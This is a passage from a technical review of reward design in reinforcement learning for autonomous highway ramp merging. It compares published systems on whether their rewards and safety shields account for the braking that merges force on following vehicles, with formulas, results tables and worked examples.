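This reward puts the ego vehicle first but also includes a term for the gap behind. Poots does not discuss it, and it slightly weakens the general criticism that rewards count only the merging vehicle, because such a term has existed since the earliest DRL work on merging. However, the reward only partly covers the follower, because it includes the length of the gap but not the difference in speed, which accounted for more than a third of the follower's braking in merge A.

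*Learning Highway Ramp Merging Via Reinforcement Learning with Temporally-Extended Actions* (Triest, Villaflor and Dolan, 2020) is a clearer example of a reward that counts only the merging vehicle. A learned policy observes the traffic and picks a high-level action, and a rule-based controller carries it out. The researchers say this division made the policy safer. They trained the policy with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which is related to PPO but doesn't limit the size of each update. According to Poots, the reward covers only success and progress along the road, and 4.2% of the policy's merges ended in a collision in tests on recorded traffic.

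Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained a DQN for a parallel-type ramp in *A deep reinforcement learning-based approach for autonomous driving in highway on-ramp merge* (2021). The network takes in the state of the surrounding traffic and chooses an acceleration or a lane change, and the reward has separate terms for the success, safety and efficiency of the merge. Poots reports that the policy had no collisions but objects that every simulated driver was uncooperative. This assumption is unrealistic but cautious, because the policy has to find an existing gap if nobody makes room in advance. The policy can still cut in, though, because in the usual simulators an uncooperative driver brakes for a car that has entered the lane.

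Poots also describes two later systems whose rewards concern only the ego vehicle. In 2022, Wu and colleagues used the RTD3 algorithm with a reward based on the vehicle's speed and state. Their vehicle had no collisions in SUMO traffic with a range of driving styles. In 2023, Nie and colleagues trained with PPO on the ego vehicle's long-term goals and added a TTC-based safety check that replaces inappropriate actions. Such a check can keep a slow vehicle from pulling out in front of a fast one, but it would have allowed merge B, and also merge A unless its threshold was above 16 s.

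### A policy that gains from other drivers' braking

Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging*, compared a DDPG policy with an MPC planner on the same simulated ramp. The ego vehicle starts about 160 m before a fixed merging point and knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of every car within 125 m. Every 0.2 s the policy sets the vehicle's jerk *u* and receives the reward

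$$r = w_1 s - w_2 - w_3 u^2$$

where *s* is +1 for a completed merge and −1 for a crash, and the *w*'s are positive weights. The constant $w_2$ is a charge for every step that passes. Apart from the crash, which takes two cars, everything in the formula belongs to the ego vehicle. The planner minimises a different cost over the next five seconds. It also penalises speed differences, acceleration and jerk, but it includes a penalty that grows as the nearest other vehicle gets closer. The learned policy's reward has no such term.

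To keep the computation manageable, the planner predicts the other cars' paths before it plans its own, so its plan cannot account for their reactions. To expose this weakness, Lubars and colleagues tested both methods in heavy traffic, where no gap was long enough and the highway cars had to slow down to let the ego vehicle in. None of the hundreds of planner settings they tried matched the combination of merging time and smoothness that any of the three trained policies achieved. The policies had an advantage because they had learned in training how the other cars would react, but they sometimes crashed.

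The researchers then used the planner to supervise the policy. At each step the program predicts the result of the policy's actions and switches to the planner if that result looks unsafe or if the planner's own path is better in every respect. The combined system merged faster and more smoothly than the planner alone and crashed about as rarely, except in a few kinds of traffic where it did slightly worse. All four measures (merge rate, crash rate, jerk and time to merge) describe the ego vehicle. Some of the smoothness may have come from the follower opening a gap, so that the ego vehicle did not have to adjust its own speed. Lubars and colleagues did not measure how hard the cars behind had to brake.

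### Limits on risk, and shields

A weighted sum always lets a policy trade some crash risk for speed. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, therefore keep a second running total beside the reward, called the cost. The policy has to maximise the expected reward $J^R$ while the expected cost $J^C$ stays below a limit η. In training this becomes

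$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \; J^R_\pi - \lambda\,\bigl(J^C_\pi - \eta\bigr)$$

where λ acts as a price on cost. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it, so the designer does not have to decide in advance how many seconds of progress a crash is worth.

The cost has three parts, which cover actual collisions, risky situations and pointless decisions. A situation is risky if a collision or a failure to merge before the lane ends is predicted, or if a car is alongside in the target lane (within 5 m and 1.5 m/s of the ego vehicle). The reward still has constants for safety and success, and a speed term of +0.1 when the ego vehicle drives close to the average traffic speed and −0.5 otherwise. This term probably helps the follower, since slow merges disturb the mainline most. The policy is trained with a discrete variant of SAC and picks one of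 five manoeuvres from the relative positions and speeds of nearby cars. An MPC controller turns the choice into steering and acceleration.

"Human-aligned" in the title refers to the person in the ego vehicle. The limit η comes from fuzzy control, a method that turns rough categories such as "conservative" or "high density" into a number. A user with a risk level of 45% in fairly light traffic gets a limit of 0.0595. In equally dense traffic, an aggressive user gets a looser limit than a conservative one. But part of the extra risk falls on the follower, who has no say in the setting, so an aggressive user would make the system protect other drivers less.

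The method also has an action shield, a filter between the policy and the vehicle. The shield predicts where the chosen manoeuvre would take the ego vehicle over the next few steps. If a lane change would put it in the stretch of road that a mainline car is about to cover, the shield replaces the lane change with braking. It also overrides accelerating or holding speed next to a car that blocks the lane, and turning right once the merge is complete. Li and colleagues assume that mainline cars keep a constant speed, so the shield does not rely on the follower slowing down. Its margin may still be small, because it compares the ego vehicle's position after five steps with the other car's position after ten. If a step is the simulator's 0.1 s, a vehicle merging at matched speed needs to be half a second of travel ahead, or 11 m at 80 km/h, probably measured between the centres of the cars. The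 shield would then allow a merge 10 m in front of the follower's bumper, although under the IDM the follower would respond by braking as hard as a car can.

They trained in medium traffic made up of IDM drivers and tested 400 merges at each of three densities.

| High density | Collisions | Average cost | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without limit or shield | 1.0% | 0.44 | 11.59 s |
| With the cost limit | 0.3% | 0.23 | 12.08 s |
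| Full method | 0.3% | 0.02 | 11.87 s |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.3% | 0.01 | 12.36 s |

The cost limit halved the average cost, and the shield accounts for most of the further fall. PPO with neither device did as well as the full method in high density, though it was slower and crashed in 1.8% of merges at medium density, against 0.5% for the full method. With one or two crashes in 400 merges, the differences between the collision rates are small. Li and colleagues conclude that the method improves safety without sacrificing traffic efficiency, but they measure efficiency by the ego vehicle's reward, success rate and merging time, and no metric covers the braking or delay of other drivers.

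Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, build more protection for the follower into both the reward and the choice of actions. Their reward for merging is

$$r = \begin{cases} -320 & \text{if the ego vehicle collides} \\ 0.7\,r_{\text{RM}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{merge}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term $r_{\text{merge}}$ marks a completed merge. The term $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the ego vehicle's speed divided by its desired speed, but it drops to zero whenever a distance is unsafe. During a lane change this rule covers the distances to four cars, including the ones behind in both lanes, so the ego vehicle gets no speed reward while it moves in front of a follower that is too close. An episode lasts at most 320 steps and each step gives a reward of at most 1, so the penalty for one collision cancels the reward from the best possible episode.

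The same distances limit which actions the vehicle may take. The system contains eleven DQNs, each trained on a different subset of four actions (speed up, slow down, hold speed, change lane). If the first network picks an unsafe action, a second network without that action chooses instead, followed by a third if necessary. A lane change counts as safe only if the distances to both the leader and the follower in the target lane are large enough, so the filter keeps the vehicle from cutting in too closely, whatever its reward.

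How much the filter protects the follower depends on how it defines a safe distance. Yan and colleagues define it as the spacing at which the car behind can still avoid a crash if the car in front brakes as hard as possible. If both cars have the same speed and brakes, this distance is speed times reaction time. The paper uses the same symbol for human reaction time and the simulation step, which is 0.125 s. If both have that value, the rule requires only 1.25 m at 10 m/s, whereas a driver who takes a second to react would need 10 m.

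In the merging tests, the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s and the ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s, so the results are limited evidence about merging at highway speed. The full system had no collisions in 1,000 episodes and completed 89.8% of its merges. An ordinary DQN, with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions, avoided collisions in 97.3% of episodes but completed only 59.3% of its merges. When some of the simulated drivers made sudden forced lane changes, the full system still avoided collisions in 95.4% of episodes. Yan and colleagues also report speed, reward and how quickly training succeeded, but they don't report how hard the followers braked or what happened behind the ego vehicle when it failed to complete a merge. The second omission matters because hesitant mergers also disturbed mainline traffic in Yoo and Langari's simulations.

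### Predicting drivers without counting them

A system can model other drivers in detail and still give their interests no weight. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a crowded lane where cars move at about 5 m/s, with gaps that can be shorter than 2 m, so the merging vehicle needs someone to yield. Each simulated driver has a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1 and compares its own time to the merging point with the merging vehicle's. If the merging vehicle's time is less than *c* times the driver's own, the driver starts following it as though it were already in the lane. A driver with *c* = 1 yields to any vehicle that would get there first, and a driver with *c* = 0 ignores the vehicle until it has merged.

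The ego vehicle cannot observe *c*, so it estimates the probability that each of up to four neighbouring drivers is cooperative. Every half second it predicts where each car would be if its driver were cooperative and if not, compares both predictions with the car's actual position, and updates the probability by Bayes' rule. The DQN receives these probabilities along with the positions and speeds, and chooses one of five changes in acceleration, hard braking at 4 m/s², or releasing the brake. In one run the vehicle slowed down as it approached the traffic, detected a cooperative driver after 13 seconds and had merged by 18 seconds.

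In 1,000 test merges, a policy without the probabilities crashed 2% of the time. Adding them cut the rate to about 0.6%, the same as for a policy given each driver's true cooperation level. All the learned policies ran out of time less often than planners that searched ahead during the drive. Inferring what other drivers will do therefore made the merge safer for everyone involved, including the follower.

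The reward, however, is −1 for a collision and +1 for reaching a point 50 m beyond the merge, with a discount factor of 0.95 per half second. The policy uses its estimate of a driver's patience only to merge sooner and avoid a crash. This makes cooperative drivers the natural ones to merge in front of, so the drivers most willing to yield are the ones who have to slow down. The effect on them may be small, because a cooperative driver starts to slow down before the ego vehicle enters the lane and probably brakes more gently than someone taken by surprise. Bouton and colleagues did not record the braking, so their results cannot show whether this is true. If the reward included a term for the follower's braking, the same probabilities could help the vehicle choose the driver who would have to brake least.

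### Is a collision penalty enough?

The case against rewards of this kind can be set out in five steps.

1. Simulated followers brake when a car cuts in, nearly always in time.
2. A forced merge therefore seldom ends in a crash and seldom incurs the collision penalty.
3. Discounting, often with a time penalty on top, makes an early merge worth more than a late one.
4. No other term falls when the follower brakes.
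5. Training therefore favours forced merges, and the policy learns to rely on other drivers' braking.

The claim about simulated followers is sound. The IDM avoids collisions by design, and Lubars and colleagues, who used SUMO's default Krauss model, let the highway cars brake to avoid a collision. Discounting also strongly favours merging early. Bouton and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so waiting three seconds (six steps) for the next gap leaves 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the reward. Poots used a factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, as did Lin and colleagues, which also leaves 74%.

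The rewards of Lubars and colleagues and Bouton and colleagues have no other term that covers the follower's braking, nor does the reward of Triest and colleagues, as Poots describes it. The argument is weaker against Wang and Chan, whose reward falls when the gap behind is short, and against Yan and colleagues, whose filter blocks lane changes too close to the follower.

There is some direct evidence that such training produces forced merges. Poots trained one policy with zero weight on surrounding vehicles and tested it on 100 merges. It crashed once but caused nine conflicts, merges in which at least one party braked hard. It would look nearly safe if judged only by collisions. By contrast, when Bouton and colleagues trained directly in dense traffic, the policy learned to stay on the ramp, where it never crashed and never merged, so they had to start training in lighter traffic. Relying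 on another driver to brake is not necessarily inconsiderate, because somebody has to make room where no gap is long enough. At the crowded Chinese ramp, the follower slowed down even in the merges classed as courteous. The better objection to these rewards is that they score a merge the same whether the follower has to brake at 1 m/s² or 6 m/s².

A defender of the simple reward can reply that a crash involves both cars, so a penalty for crashing protects the other driver too. The toy example from the merging task, in which letting the other car pass leaves 74% of the reward, shows how far this goes. Let a completed merge be worth 1 and a crash −*K*, and let *p* be the probability that cutting in ends in a crash. Cutting in then pays if

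$$(1-p) - Kp > 0.74, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{0.26}{1+K}$$

The limit is 13% with *K* = 1, as before, 1.2% with *K* = 20, and 0.08% with *K* = 320. So a heavy penalty does give the follower a margin, provided that tighter merges are more likely to end in a crash.

The reply's weakness is that *p* is the probability of a crash in the simulator. If simulated followers always brake in time, *p* is zero and the penalty has no effect, whatever its size. Crashes in simulation happen mainly when the ego vehicle cuts in too close for even a very quick driver to avoid it, so the policy learns to stay just outside that distance. A person who needs a second to react requires much more room. A designer could correct part of this without changing the reward by adding inattentive drivers to the simulated traffic. If 2% of followers failed to brake for a car that cut in, a policy trained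 with *K* = 20 would earn more reward by waiting.

Cost limits and shields strengthen the reply because they act before a crash happens. The shield of Li and colleagues checks whether the merge would be safe over the next few steps if the follower did nothing, so it relies less on the follower's brakes. The safe distance of Yan and colleagues assumes that the follower will brake as hard as it can once it has reacted. Both rules still test only for crashes. With the short time steps given above and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, Yan's rule requires about 12 m in merge A, where the follower has 32.5 m, so it allows the merge, as does Li's shield. Yet an IDM follower brakes at 3.1 m/s² in that merge, hard enough to slow the cars behind it, and a collision penalty, however large, would not discourage such a merge.

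## Reward functions that count the nearest vehicles in part

A designer can discourage merges like A by penalizing the policy when the follower brakes. Lin and colleagues did this in 2019, more than four years before RACE-SM. Poots cites their paper and lists the trailing vehicle's braking among the things its reward considers, but counts it as one of the two systems that do not cover surrounding vehicles comprehensively. The broad claim that earlier rewards ignore surrounding vehicles is therefore wrong for at least one paper that Poots reviews. The milder claim, that they do not cover those vehicles comprehensively, has to be checked against the formulas.

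### A price on the follower's braking

The ego vehicle in Lin and colleagues' simulation senses every car within 200 m. Its state has eleven numbers, which are its own acceleration and the speed and distance to the merging point of five vehicles (the ego vehicle, the two cars ahead of it on the mainline and the two behind). If fewer than two cars are in range ahead or behind, the software inserts imaginary ones at the edge of the range, travelling at the speed limit, because a real car could be just beyond it. The researchers left out the other cars' accelerations, which sensors measure poorly. The policy therefore never observes the follower's braking directly and has to learn which gaps and speeds cause it.

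From this state, DDPG computes an acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s². The policy controls the ego vehicle from 100 m before the merging point to 100 m after it. The vehicle enters this zone at 22 to 27 m/s, while the mainline cars prefer speeds around the limit of 29 m/s (65 mph). Two terms of the reward involve other cars, and both apply at every step of 0.1 s:

$$r_{\text{mid}} = -0.015\left(|w| + \frac{|\bar v - v_m|}{5}\right), \qquad r_{\text{brake}} = -0.015\,\frac{|a_f|}{4.5}$$

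The midway term, $r_{\text{mid}}$, applies from the merging point. Its variable *w* is the difference between the gaps ahead of and behind the ego vehicle, divided by their sum, so it is 0 in the centre and 1 when the ego vehicle touches a neighbour. The speed $\bar v$ is the average of the leader's and follower's speeds, and $v_m$ is the ego vehicle's speed. The braking term, $r_{\text{brake}}$, applies anywhere in the zone when the follower's acceleration $a_f$ is negative. The divisor, 4.5 m/s², is the maximum deceleration in normal braking.

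The other terms in the formula all concern the ego vehicle. It receives a penalty proportional to its jerk, with a weight that Lin and colleagues varied between 0 and 0.015. It loses 0.5 if it stops and 1 if it comes within 2.5 m of another car, which counts as a collision, and it gains 1 for getting through the zone. Any of these three events ends the episode.

Summed over the steps, the braking term reduces the total reward by 0.033 for each metre per second that the follower loses. Braking at 1 m/s² for a second therefore incurs the same penalty as braking at 5 m/s² for a fifth of a second. The term measures how much speed the follower loses but not how harshly it brakes, and a squared penalty would have covered both. It also penalises braking unrelated to the merge, such as braking for a car further ahead.

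The midway term covers some of what the braking term misses, since it penalises merging slowly or close to either neighbouring vehicle. But it ignores the size of the gap, so the centre of a 30 m gap scores as well as the centre of a 100 m gap, and only the braking term distinguishes the two. Poots may have had this in mind when calling the coverage incomplete, because RACE-SM rewards large gaps, though it has no term for the follower's braking.

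### Rewarded in training, missing from the results

Lin and colleagues tested the policy for each jerk weight on about 19,000 merges. With weights up to 0.00075, none ended in a collision. At 0.00075 the average jerk was 1.52 m/s³, 73% lower than the 5.68 m/s³ with no jerk penalty. Heavier penalties led to collisions, probably because the ego vehicle no longer changed speed sharply enough to avoid them. In more than 80% of merges, the ego vehicle merged ahead of the first following car. The researchers attributed this to the reward, since merging ahead takes less time and generally less jerk.

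A merge counted as a success if the vehicle cleared the zone without a stop or collision, "regardless of braking by the main-road vehicles". The six test metrics are the collision rate, the ego vehicle's average jerk, acceleration and speed, and the shares of merges ahead and behind. None measures the follower's braking, although the training software read it from the simulator at every step to compute the reward.

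The followers probably braked often. A mainline car entered with a probability of 0.5 each second, so a ramp vehicle arriving at a random moment would meet a gap of about three seconds on average (it is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one). At 29 m/s, that is about 82 m from bumper to bumper. With the IDM values used for merges A and B, the follower would brake at about 1.7 m/s² even if the ramp vehicle entered the centre of the gap at matching speed. It is unknown whether the policy caused more or less braking than this.

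The researchers also did not vary the weight on the follower's braking. They trained policies across a range of jerk weights and plotted collisions against jerk, which shows how much passenger comfort can improve before the vehicle starts to crash. Doing the same with the braking weight would have shown how much braking the term prevents and how much time the ego vehicle loses as a result. The paper therefore shows that a reward can include the follower, but not whether the follower benefits.

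Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) use the same reward in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, but with SAC, slower traffic (about 8 m/s) and a jerk weight of 0.015. They randomised the simulated drivers' preferred speed, time gap and braking so that the policy would meet a range of behaviour in training. A policy trained in ordinary IDM traffic completed 98.5% of its merges without a collision in that traffic, but only 56.0% in randomised traffic. One trained in randomised traffic completed 99.3%. Leaving preferred speed out of the randomisation reduced this to 65.0%, so the first policy had apparently come to depend on other vehicles driving at similar speeds.

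The tests report only this success rate and an average reward. In a third, more realistic simulator called LimSim, the policy trained in randomised traffic succeeded in 98.2% of merges with an average reward of −0.0069, while the policy trained in ordinary traffic succeeded in 95.2% with an average reward of 0.0029. If nearly every merge earns +1, a negative average means that other penalties outweigh the successes. These could be for poor positioning, jerk, stops or the follower's braking, but Lin, Xie and Liu do not break the total down. The policy that crashed less may therefore have been harder on the cars behind it, but the published figures do not show whether it was.

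Poots acknowledges that authors rarely report conflict rates or effects on surrounding vehicles. The comparison of RACE-SM with four earlier methods uses only collision rates, and both RACE-SM and Lin and colleagues' policy have a rate of zero.

### Merges A and B under this reward

In merge A, the merging car joins at 24 m/s and the follower first brakes at 3.1 m/s². In merge B, the merging car joins three seconds later at 26 m/s and the follower brakes at 0.9 m/s². If Lin and colleagues' reward protects the follower, it should favour B.

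If only braking is counted, making the follower brake for two seconds at 3 m/s² is penalized less than waiting three seconds to merge. The braking penalty is 20 × 0.015 × 3/4.5 = 0.20, while the wait reduces a success reward of 1 by 0.26. By the same arithmetic, if nothing else counted, a policy would gain from slowing the follower by up to about 8 m/s (28 km/h) to save three seconds.

The midway term narrows the difference. Just after merge A, the gap ahead is 42.5 m and the gap behind is 32.5 m, so *w* is 10/75, or 0.13. The speed mismatch adds 2/5, or 0.4. Multiplying the total of 0.53 by 0.015 gives a penalty of 0.008 per step. Merge B is centred and at matched speed, so it starts with no penalty.

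A fuller estimate must cover both merges through the 100 m beyond the merging point, which takes about four seconds. The figures below assume that the ego vehicle in A accelerates at 1 m/s² to 26 m/s, that the leader holds 26 m/s and that the follower obeys the IDM. They leave out jerk and discount everything to the moment of merge A.

| | Merge A | Merge B |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward | 0.68 | 0.50 |
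| Follower's braking | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Midway position and speed | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The two merges score almost the same. The braking in A lowers the reward by only 0.07 because the IDM follower brakes less as the ego vehicle speeds up, slowing by about 2.1 m/s in total. If a more nervous driver braked at 3 m/s² for the full two seconds, the penalty would be about 0.18, and B would score clearly higher.

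The result is close enough to depend on the weights. Raising the braking weight from 0.015 to 0.025 would put B slightly ahead. Doubling the success reward would put A ahead by about 0.19, and removing the midway term would do so by about 0.13. The midway term, which Lin and colleagues justify by the ego vehicle's safety, therefore discourages the disruptive merge more here than the term for the follower's braking does. The discount matters most, and without it B would win by about 0.90 to 0.75.

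On Lin and colleagues' ramp the vehicle could not choose B, because the merging point is fixed and merging later means arriving later. A vehicle that enters the zone at 24 m/s reaches the point in about four seconds. If it brakes and then accelerates as hard as the limits allow, it can delay its arrival by only about half a second and still arrive at 26 m/s. A delay of three seconds would make it merge far below the speed of the traffic, which holds up the cars behind more than a prompt merge does. This may help to explain why the vehicle so often merged ahead of the follower. On a parallel ramp the vehicle can wait alongside the traffic without slowing down, so the same weights could produce quite different behaviour.

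### Aiming for the middle of the gap

The idea of steering for the centre of a gap predates Lin and colleagues' paper. Nishi, Doshi and Prokhorov trained a policy this way on recorded traffic in *Freeway Merging in Congested Traffic based on Multipolicy Decision Making* (2017). A journal article, *Merging in Congested Freeway Traffic Using Multipolicy Decision Making*, followed in 2019. Their method, the passive actor-critic, learns without trial and error, because a real car cannot try out manoeuvres that might end in a crash. It uses recordings of human driving and a model of how the ego vehicle responds to its own controls.

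The policy minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. Written to match the researchers' description in words, the cost inside a gap is

$$q = 1 - \exp\left[-10\left(1-\frac{2x}{g}\right)^2 - 10\,\Delta v^2\right]$$

where *x* is the distance from the leader back to the ego vehicle, *g* the distance from the leader back to the follower, and Δ*v* the difference between the ego vehicle's speed and the follower's. The cost is zero in the exact centre at matched speed. At 40% of the way along the gap it is 0.33, and at a quarter of the way 0.92, so the policy has a strong incentive to stay near the middle. Outside the gap the cost can reach 10. A separate charge grows with the ego vehicle's own acceleration.

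Matching the follower's speed avoids the braking that a slow merge would force on it. This reward therefore protects the follower fairly well without measuring anything the follower does. Like Lin and colleagues' midway term, though, it ignores the gap's size, so a vehicle at the centre of a gap that is much too short receives no penalty.

The program considers the four mainline cars that border three neighbouring gaps. It computes the expected future cost of merging into each gap and heads for the gap with the lowest, though it can switch gaps on the way. In one example, the vehicle first aimed for the gap behind a certain car, then switched to the gap in front of it. Nishi and colleagues call the switch reasonable because the first plan would have required the ego vehicle to brake hard.

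The method was tested on 637 merges from 45 minutes of video of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, filmed during the evening rush. It succeeded in 92% of them, about as often as a policy told to use the gap that the human driver had chosen. It failed when a follower accelerated to close the gap or a leader braked hard. The reported results include success rates and average costs, but nothing about the cars behind. The other cars probably followed their recorded paths. If so, no follower could brake for the automated vehicle, and the test could not have measured how much braking it caused.

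### A system that observes the follower but rewards only the gap ahead

Poots credits one other system with partial coverage, the one in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Dang and colleagues, 2022). It uses a discrete version of SAC to choose among five manoeuvres. The ego vehicle observes the closest vehicles within 150 m in its own and adjacent lanes, including cars behind.

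The reward has five terms. Three penalise collisions, lane changes and time spent in the merging lane, with by far the largest weight on collisions, and a fourth rewards the ego vehicle's speed. The fifth penalises the ego vehicle for following the vehicle in front by less than 1.2 seconds, or 30 m at 25 m/s. It adds no penalty if the ego vehicle cuts in 5 m ahead of another car. By this formula, the system belongs with those that count only the merging vehicle, and Poots's description of it is generous.

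The simulated human drivers are required to take more account of other vehicles than the ego vehicle is. They change lanes using the MOBIL rule (minimising overall braking induced by lane changes), which weighs the braking that a lane change imposes on others.

A safety controller does take the follower into account. It predicts the paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours a few steps ahead. If the paths would collide, it replaces the chosen manoeuvre with the one that keeps the largest minimum distance from the relevant cars, which for a lane change include the cars behind. The controller checks only for collisions, and in merge A none would occur for about 16 seconds even if nobody reacted, so it would allow the merge.

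When it predicted seven steps ahead, the system had no collisions at any of three traffic densities. Without the controller, the same algorithm crashed in 17% of tests in light traffic and 10% in heavy traffic. But Liu and colleagues ran only 30 test episodes, and 30 episodes without a crash are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10%. The ego vehicle sometimes started on the ramp and sometimes on the mainline, so not every episode tested a merge.

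The only other result is the ego vehicle's average speed, which in heavy traffic was 25 m/s, against 22.5 m/s without the controller. An ordinary PPO policy also avoided collisions there, so the two policies would have ranked equally on collisions alone. But it drove at only 11 m/s, which on a real highway would have held up everyone behind. In such cases, rewarding the ego vehicle's own speed also helps the follower.

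### A mainline car that makes room

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous lane-changing in ramp merge area based on deep reinforcement learning*, reward an automated car based on how its lane change affects the traffic upstream. The car is already on the highway, in the outer of two mainline lanes, and as it nears the ramp it can move to the inner lane to avoid a conflict with a merging vehicle. Merges cause displaced lane changes like this one, which can also do harm. In the simulation the outer lane averages 80 km/h and the inner lane 100 km/h, so the car typically enters the inner lane about 5.6 m/s slower than the traffic there.

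The car receives data on vehicles up to 300 m away in both directions, but its state includes only the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane and a vehicle on the ramp. The algorithm is a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a DQN that uses two networks so that it does not overestimate Q-values. With the penalties written as positive amounts, the reward is

$$r = \omega_1 \frac{v}{v_{\max}} + \omega_5 \frac{v_f}{v_{\max}} - \omega_2 L - \omega_3 |a| - \omega_4 |a_f|$$

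where *v* and $v_f$ are the speeds of the car and its follower, $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit, and *L* is 1 when the car changes lane. The terms with *a* and $a_f$ apply only when the car or its follower brakes in an emergency. "Upstream traffic" in this reward therefore means one vehicle, the follower in the lane that the car joins. Braking of the kind in merge A would probably not count as an emergency, although the follower's lower speed would still reduce the reward slightly.

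With the two follower terms, the car changed lanes earlier, well before the ramp, and left a larger gap to the car behind. It made 15.8% fewer emergency stops or near-stops than a version without those terms, and 49.8% fewer than SUMO's standard lane-changing model, while its average speed stayed within 1% of both. Both reductions are in the automated car's own emergency braking, although the two terms concern the follower's.

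Luo and colleagues report the follower's braking in another experiment, which compared weights that favour safety with weights that favour speed. With the safety weights, the follower braked in an emergency 46.6% less often and drove 4.0% faster, and the car itself braked in an emergency 16.4% less often without a noticeable loss of speed. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that a reward can be tuned to help the car behind. But the safety weights penalise both cars' emergency braking more heavily, so the improvement could come partly from the car being more cautious for its own sake. Part of the effect also comes from the car changing lanes less. As the inner lane filled up, the follower's emergency braking fell from 11.3 to 3.3 per hundred runs because the car found fewer gaps and stayed in its lane.

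### How far upstream the rewards reach

| System | Cars in the state | Other cars in the reward | Results for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | two ahead and two behind, within 200 m | leader and follower | none |
| Lin, Xie and Liu | two ahead and two behind | leader and follower | none |
| Nishi and colleagues | leader and follower of each of three gaps | leader and follower | none |
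| Liu and colleagues | closest cars within 150 m | car ahead | none |
| Luo and colleagues | four mainline neighbours and a ramp vehicle, within 300 m | follower in the lane it joins | emergency braking and speed |

None of these rewards includes any car behind the first follower. Lin and colleagues' state includes the second follower's position and speed, but their reward has no term for that car. Their policy also stops controlling the merging car about four seconds after the merge. Tang and Hu's measurements imply that slowing takes 1.7 seconds to pass from one driver to the next, so by then it would have reached only two or three cars.

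The reward does not have to be limited to the nearest vehicles. A policy on the road can act only on what its sensors detect, but the reward is used only in training, where the simulator knows the speed of every car on the highway. A designer could penalize the policy when the tenth car back brakes without adding anything to the vehicle.

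## Methods that train many vehicles together or steer the whole flow

In the systems described so far, only one vehicle learns. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several automated vehicles learn at once, some on the ramp and some on the mainline, and the designer chooses how their rewards depend on one another. If a mainline car is rewarded when a ramp car merges, it can learn to slow down and make room. How far this takes account of surrounding traffic depends on whose outcomes the rewards include. Human-driven vehicles don't learn and usually have no reward of their own, so rewards that cover every learning vehicle can still leave out many of the drivers on the road.

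### Sharing rewards between neighbours

Several later systems build on the one that Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, trained in a modified version of highway-env. Automated and human-driven vehicles share one mainline lane and a ramp that ends in a 100 m merge lane. The hardest setting has four to six automated vehicles and three to five human-driven ones. Every 0.2 s, each automated vehicle speeds up, slows down, holds its speed or changes lane. The reward for its own trip is

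$$r_i = 200\,r_c + r_s + 4\,r_h + 4\,r_m$$

The collision term $r_c$ is −1 for a crash. The speed term $r_s$ rises from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. The headway term $r_h$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the time gap to the car ahead to 1.2 s, so it is negative when the gap is shorter than 1.2 s. The late-merging term $r_m$ approaches −1 as a ramp vehicle nears the end of its lane, like the penalty in *CARGO*.

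A designer could train every vehicle on its own $r_i$, or give all of them the average over the whole team. Chen and colleagues chose something in between, an average over the neighbourhood:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{|\nu_i|}\sum_{j\in\nu_i} r_j$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the set containing vehicle *i* and its neighbours, and $|\nu_i|$ is the number of vehicles in it. Only automated vehicles have an $r_j$, so only they count.

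An example with these weights shows why sharing rewards can make a mainline car yield. Suppose an automated mainline car slows from 25 to 20 m/s for three seconds to let in an automated ramp car. Its speed term falls by 0.25 per step, or 3.75 over the fifteen steps. If the gap saves the ramp car from waiting ten steps at the very end of its lane, that car avoids a penalty of up to 40. With individual rewards, the mainline car loses 3.75 by yielding and gains nothing in return. If the two cars share the average of their rewards, each gains up to about 18. But if a person drives the ramp car, no reward includes its waiting penalty, so the mainline car again loses 3.75 by yielding.

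Averaging over the whole team would give the same incentive, but it makes learning harder. With six cars, five-sixths of each car's reward depends on what the others did, and the learning algorithm has to work out from many noisy episodes which part the car caused. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the team average worked reasonably well with few automated vehicles but failed in the hardest setting, where its test reward was below zero. Cars trained on the neighbourhood average still learned to merge in that setting.

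They did not test purely individual rewards, so the experiments do not show that sharing caused the yielding. The headway term could also explain it. A car following 24 m behind another at 25 m/s has a headway under 1.2 s and receives a penalty of 0.89 per step. Slowing to 20 m/s removes that penalty and lowers the speed reward by only 0.25, so the car gains by dropping back whether or not another car wants to merge.

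All the automated vehicles use the same network, which is called parameter sharing. Each vehicle gets an action based on its own observations, but every vehicle's experience updates the same weights. The network therefore learns the tasks of both ramp and mainline cars, and it still works when vehicles enter or leave.

### A supervisor that puts ramp vehicles first

This network's output passes through two filters before it reaches the vehicles. The first, action masking, gives a probability of almost zero to moves that make no sense, such as changing into a lane that does not exist or speeding up at top speed. The second, a safety supervisor, is meant to prevent crashes, which masking does not do.

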